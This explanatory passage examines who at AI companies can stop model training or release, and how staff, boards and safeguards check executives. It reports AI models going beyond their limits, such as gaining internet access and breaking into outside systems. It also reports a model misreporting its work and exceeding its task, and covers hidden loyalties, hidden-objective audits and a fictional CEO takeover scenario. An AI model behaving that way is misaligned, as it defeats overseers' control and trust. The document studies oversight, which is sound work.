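The new monitoring also changed who can stop a test. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, responders had seen no need to stop a suspicious test. The new rule requires people who want to continue to show that it is safe. This probably makes a stop more likely than any change to the board would, since few boards could meet within half an hour.

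Another failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese account of a later OpenAI post, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so research teams no longer have to build their own off switches. It is unclear who may give the order.

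### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

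Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons publicly, but it is unclear from press reports who made the decision, whether the SSC took part, or what pass mark the model failed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a disobedient model once its hacking ability is High or above, so that rule may have led to the decision. It may also have been a judgment about product quality, since customers don't want software that misreports its work.

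Holding back a model weeks before its launch is stronger evidence of restraint than promising to do so. But the original Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade and kept its main product. The company was also under investigation over the Hugging Face attack, and another incident would have been very damaging. We can't tell whether the same managers would have held the model back if a rival had just overtaken them.

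Jackson (2026) raises a similar objection in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. That wording does not specify which decisions must go to either body.

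### Anthropic's pause

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

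It is unclear who ordered this pause or whether the directors or trustees were involved. The remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's policy probably did not require it, because they depend on how far ahead or how careful competitors are. Management therefore seems to have acted at its own discretion, as OpenAI's did.

These cases show that managers sometimes stop their own work after a visible failure, but they don't show that anyone could have stopped managers who wanted to continue. The SSC's two formal requests for delays are better evidence of a check from outside management.

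### Evaluators inside the company, and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. Both commitments are public pledges by chief executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the pledges promise access, and that neither company has described an outsider with the power to stop anything.

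Access could still be valuable. An evaluator with no deadline might have investigated the agents' message board in May, two months before OpenAI understood its significance. In the earlier condition, embedded evaluators raise *d*, the chance of detecting a breach, but they raise *c*, the chance that someone acts on it, only if they can take their findings to people with authority, such as the SSC or Anthropic's trustees. If they report only to the managers whose decisions they are checking, those managers can keep a warning from going further.

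On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so no court can make a company honour it.

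The same terms would also affect companies differently. OpenAI already has a safety committee, whereas at Meta and xAI the committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but someone else must decide what to do about it. Neither an auditor nor a committee can block a release unless the company gives it that power.

### The argument of *Who Can Say No?*

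Rosenbacke and colleagues published the most developed proposal for filling this gap in October 2026. They argue that organisations give up human control one delegation at a time, rather than having it taken from them, until no one is in a position to refuse. In their view, real control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and who are accountable if they fail to act.

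They want every AI developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer to who can stop a model's training or release must include a named decision-maker, a date, and a number that others can measure. It must also include a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done so. OpenAI's August announcement would fail because it doesn't name a decision-maker, although it includes dates, figures and a stop that OpenAI used.

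They propose that each major decision be recorded in writing beforehand, with the name of the person responsible and any objections. They would also place a supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, who could block large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of agents outside a closed environment. Each company would publish how long a model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for what that team must finish before the next step.

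Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. The team would finish checking the third model ten months after it was ready, when the company had already built two more. The paper's concern is that companies will start the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one. It does not claim that checking must always be faster than building.

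The paper is most convincing when it distinguishes the ability to inspect a model's training or release from the authority to stop it, a distinction the September pledges blur. Its first step is also realistic, because a company could publish the names and records without slowing down or revealing technical secrets.

Naming a decision-maker would change less than it seems. Musk could truthfully name himself as the person who can stop any model at xAI, and nobody would gain any power over him. Naming the person responsible makes a breach easier to see, but someone still has to impose a penalty. It may also make people cautious in the wrong way, since a manager who fears blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper acknowledges this risk and proposes judging the process behind a decision rather than its outcome.

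The supervisor would have real power, but at first only by contract. The paper concedes that a company might withdraw if stopping could mean losing years of work. The paper's historical model is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could expel those that failed its examinations. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to do business. AI companies have no equivalent, so the paper proposes that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of their support. But the cloud providers with the most leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares in them, and profit when they train and sell more models. The paper accepts that lasting supervision will need legislation.

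The evidence for the proposals is thin. The authors collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to flight recorders, to show that societies have often given someone the power to say no. They chose the examples as illustrations, so the collection can't show how often such safeguards work. In some of their examples, the safeguard failed. Switzerland's bank supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it didn't use the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

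## Staff as a check, and what changes when AI does their work

Even if nobody outside management can stop a model, managers still need people to build it. Employees can refuse a task, warn others or leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and got the board's firing of the chief executive reversed. But employees have had mixed results when trying to hold executives to a promise, partly because speaking up mostly hurts the person who does it and mostly benefits strangers.

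### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the terms that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the clause, while former colleagues who had signed could not. Current employees could hardly object to terms they would first see when they left.

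Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and had his signature on them. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

The staff won quickly without threatening to resign, probably because the clause affected nearly everyone at OpenAI. The company also recruits researchers by offering them equity, which is worth less if the company can take it back. OpenAI had much less to lose by dropping the clause than by making its offers less attractive to recruits.

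Staff were less able to hold OpenAI to a promise about safety research. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike continued his work at Anthropic, so he lost less by leaving than he might have, but his resignation did not secure the promised computing power. Almost all of his colleagues had a personal stake in their equity, but few had one in this promise.

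### The right to warn, and California's law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all the current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
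- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They had little leverage over their employers beyond bad publicity, and most had already left. Later that year, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns.

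California turned part of the request into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". That term covers certain ways a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

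A company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly.

The quarterly reports the law now requires may matter more than the right to sue, because they give boards information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. In 2023 OpenAI's directors depended on a few insiders who chose to come to them.

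The protection is narrow, though. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may fall outside it, and it doesn't cover going to a journalist. It is also doubtful whether an executive's misuse of the company's models to gain power would count as a catastrophic risk before anyone was hurt. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. The attorney general's first anonymised summary of reports under the new law is not due until 2027, so there is no official count of how many people have used that law.

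### The 2026 letter and a resignation

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, staff and executives of rival companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that signers came from nearly a dozen firms. The statement had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by 2 August.

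The signers made no threats and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause.

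Most of them risked little by signing, since their bosses had signed too. The signers include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July. Some employees evidently thought signing was risky even when their chief executive agreed.

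The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can restrain their leaders. Four of its signers, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah, are a majority of the seven people who now decide how to vote Anthropic's founder share. These four had more power over Anthropic's pace than any petition could give them.

The letter's main effect may have been to change what people expected others to do. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. People who would act only if others did could now see that more than a thousand colleagues at competing firms shared their concern. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the letter in August. In September, the chief executives pledged to admit outside evaluators, but nothing public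 shows that they did so because of the letter.

In another 2026 letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Each company could refuse on its own. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the letter affected its terms.

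Jacob Coxon acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and feared AI systems that could improve themselves. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

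Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, and his post drew more than 115 million views. But Anthropic could easily replace one researcher, and no known policy change resulted from his departure.

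He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that competition would lead the company to cut corners later. California's law would have been of limited use to him, because it protects reports of a specific danger or violation, and he was making a forecast about the whole industry.

### Why the check could weaken

In each of these cases, the company needed its employees. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) what could happen when leaders need employees less. The paper is mainly about seizing control of a country, but much of its argument is about what happens inside AI companies. Like Myerson, Forethought starts from the point that even dictators need other people's support, and it identifies three ways AI could remove that need.

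The most direct way to lose the check that staff provide is to have an AI workforce that is loyal to the institution's leaders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company replaces senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to observe ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that such limits would reduce productivity. The system then carries out legal but unethical orders that a human engineer might have refused or reported.

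AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, meaning that they appear to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely beneficiaries. Today, building in a hidden loyalty would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice what the work was for. With fewer human developers, fewer people could notice.

The third possibility is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most capable models. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous ones further. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but if executives are exempt from such restrictions, they will have better tools than the people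 who are supposed to check them.

AI could lower *d*, the chance of detection in the earlier condition for a self-enforcing agreement, because fewer people would see what the company is doing. Suppose a secret and improper project needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92%. If the project needs only five people, that chance falls to about 23%.

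AI would also reduce *L*, the damage staff can do by leaving. Suppose that a company's leader would lose 100 if all its researchers left, that *d* is 0.8 and *c*, the chance of a joint response, is 0.5, and that the leader would gain 10 by breaking a promise. The threat to leave deters the leader as long as *L* is above 25. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the work AI can take over, staff can enforce the promise until AI can do three-quarters of their work.

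The loss may not shrink so evenly. If people still have to do one essential step, their departure could stop everything. *L* would then stay high until AI could do that step too, so the staff's power could look intact until shortly before it disappeared. A small group of indispensable people can agree on a joint response more easily than a thousand can, but a leader can also choose, reward or replace them more easily.

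### How much of the work AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders have not been able to check them. The 26% refers to work that Claude does under human supervision, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose a quarter of its researchers without noticing, or that nobody sees what Claude does. The speed of the increase over six months is more worrying for this argument than the level.

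Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more capable than the systems of that time. There are other reasons to doubt that a leader could soon do without people. An AI company also needs chips, data centres, customers and the tolerance of governments, which its engineers don't control. AI might even improve detection, since software can read far more records than a human reviewer.

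A leader who wants to avoid oversight would also have to trust the AI. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model tended to exceed its authorised task, which would make it hard for such a leader to rely on. If developers learn to make models reliably do what they are told, they will remove one safety risk but also make the models more useful to that leader.

### A scenario of a quiet takeover

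*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes one way this could end. It is a scenario, not a prediction, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In July 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. AI systems already do most of the company's research, and he has private use of one that keeps no record of his requests. He secretly makes the company's next models loyal to him. The few employees who help him don't know what they are helping with.

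The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, which formally leaves him one voter among several. But the committee has little control despite its formal power, because it relies on advice from an AI system that already serves him. By the end, he governs through a figurehead president.

The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that everyone else finds those goals hard to check, that one company has a clear lead, and that its chief executive wants power enough to take it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, because someone who can't verify an AI system's goals can't tell whether it is loyal to him or only exploiting him.

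Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These guesses vary too widely for us to know how likely the outcome is. The scenario is more useful for showing a missing check, because one person had a powerful tool that nobody else could monitor.

### Substitutes for staff who can refuse

Forethought proposes safeguards that would do some of the work employees do now. They would apply, for example, if a chief executive asked for private use of an internal model that lacks the usual restrictions.

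The company would first require several people to approve sensitive actions, such as using an unrestricted model, changing how the next model is trained or starting a very large computing job. It would list these actions in advance, and the computer system would block each one until enough authorised people had agreed. Riskier actions would need more approvals. Different human teams would also control different stages of development, even if AI could do all of it. The rules would have to apply to the chief executive, who might otherwise demand an exemption.

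Requiring several approvals is a weaker check if the chief executive can choose the approvers. Suppose each eligible person independently has a 20% chance of going along with an improper request. If the rules name three people and all must agree, the request has a 0.8% chance of succeeding. If the chief executive may pick any three of ten, he needs only three willing people among them, and the chance rises to about 32%. At least one approver should therefore be someone he can't choose or dismiss, such as a member of OpenAI's SSC or one of Anthropic's trustees.

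If the approvers said yes, the system would record what the chief executive asked the model to do. People he doesn't control would keep a copy he couldn't alter. Reviewers would compare the record with his stated reason and look for patterns over weeks, since a single request may seem harmless. Forethought also suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent parties if somebody asks for help with a coup.

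Logs help only if someone reads them and acts on them. Anthropic's test records held evidence of its models' break-ins for months before anyone searched them, and OpenAI's responders let a suspicious test continue. People won't be able to read all the records, so AI will have to do much of the reviewing. The reviewer should preferably be a model from another developer, which is unlikely to share any hidden loyalty of the model under review.

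Auditors would next examine the models themselves for hidden aims as well as ordinary faults. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internals, training data and training code. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and later check that nobody had changed it. A separate team would try to defeat the whole set of safeguards, as a dishonest executive might.

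*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment that suggests why access matters. The researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. Four teams are a small sample, the researchers built the test themselves, and a far more capable model might hide its aim better.

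The fourth safeguard is to share access, so that the chief executive is not the only person with the model. Forethought suggests that boards, many employees, auditors and officials from more than one political party should have tools as good as those of the leaders they oversee. A model that helps an auditor find security holes could also help a thief exploit them, so Forethought would share planning and strategy tools widely, give hacking tools first to those protecting critical systems, and keep military tools under several government bodies.

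Finally, the model itself might refuse an improper request. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. A passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

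OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". The wording is a promise from OpenAI about how people may use its models, whereas Anthropic's is an instruction to the model that explicitly covers Anthropic itself.

Employees who want to refuse have to find out whether their colleagues will join them. AI models have almost no such coordination problem, because all copies of a model have much the same training, and if one reliably refuses, the others probably will too. But because the copies are so similar, a leader who can retrain the model or switch to another version may remove every refusal at once.

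Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to take part in something wrong, but it should not resist by force or deception or undermine "appropriately sanctioned" people who stop or correct it. This limit is reasonable while nobody can be sure a model's judgment is sound. It also means the model can't protect its refusals from the people who control its training, so other people have to protect them.

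### What companies are known to use

Companies introduced most of the measures below to stop thieves, hackers or misbehaving models. Whether these measures would also stop a chief executive is mostly unknown.

| Safeguard | Publicly known use | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Several people's approval | In May 2025 Anthropic announced two-person authorisation for access to model weights | Whether executives can override it |
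| Logs that others can read | OpenAI monitors its agents under the 30-minute alert rule; Anthropic keeps searchable test records | Whether anyone outside management can read the full logs |
| Audits | Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a search for hidden goals; Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access for embedded evaluators | No known outside audit has had full access to training data and code |
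| Shared access | Government institutes and other outside testers try some models before release | Whether they can use models that companies keep for themselves |
| Models that refuse | Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on the constitution | Some specialised models don't fully fit it; training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour |

### Who can rewrite the rules

A chief executive who can change an AI model's instructions may not need to get around them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, objects to Anthropic's constitution for its model because the company "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". The essay compares the constitution to the eighteenth-century reforms of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose successors were free to abandon his values. A contributor to Lawfare similarly argues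 that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's text does not set out to do this.

Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution and warns that parts of it may later look deeply wrong. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. A badly worded rule that nobody could change might indeed be dangerous. But Anthropic could keep the document open to correction without having the power to change all of it alone. For example, it could require the Trust's consent before weakening the passages about power and leave the rest to management.

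Publication gives some protection even without such a rule, because outsiders can compare versions and ask why a passage was removed. They still can't tell from the text whether the company trained a particular model to follow it. They would need audits and shared access to establish that.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because removing an established safeguard alerts others. The less a safeguard slows research, the harder it is for a leader to find an excuse to remove it.

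*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes a more independent check, an outside board of five to seven members charged with preventing an AI dictatorship. Anthropic would contractually guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's deployment by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a formal petition from employees.

A 90-day delay would set a company back in an industry that replaces its leading models within months, and the power to impose one would give employees an option short of resigning. But the delay would come too late if "deployment" meant only public release, since the dangers Forethought describes can arise from models that a company uses internally. The petition would also work only if enough employees knew what the company was doing and hadn't been chosen by its leaders for their loyalty. Forethought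 recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can replace them. Anthropic's employee shares already give staff votes on a few matters, but a right to petition against a particular model would require a new agreement. Staff are in a better position to demand one while the company still needs them.
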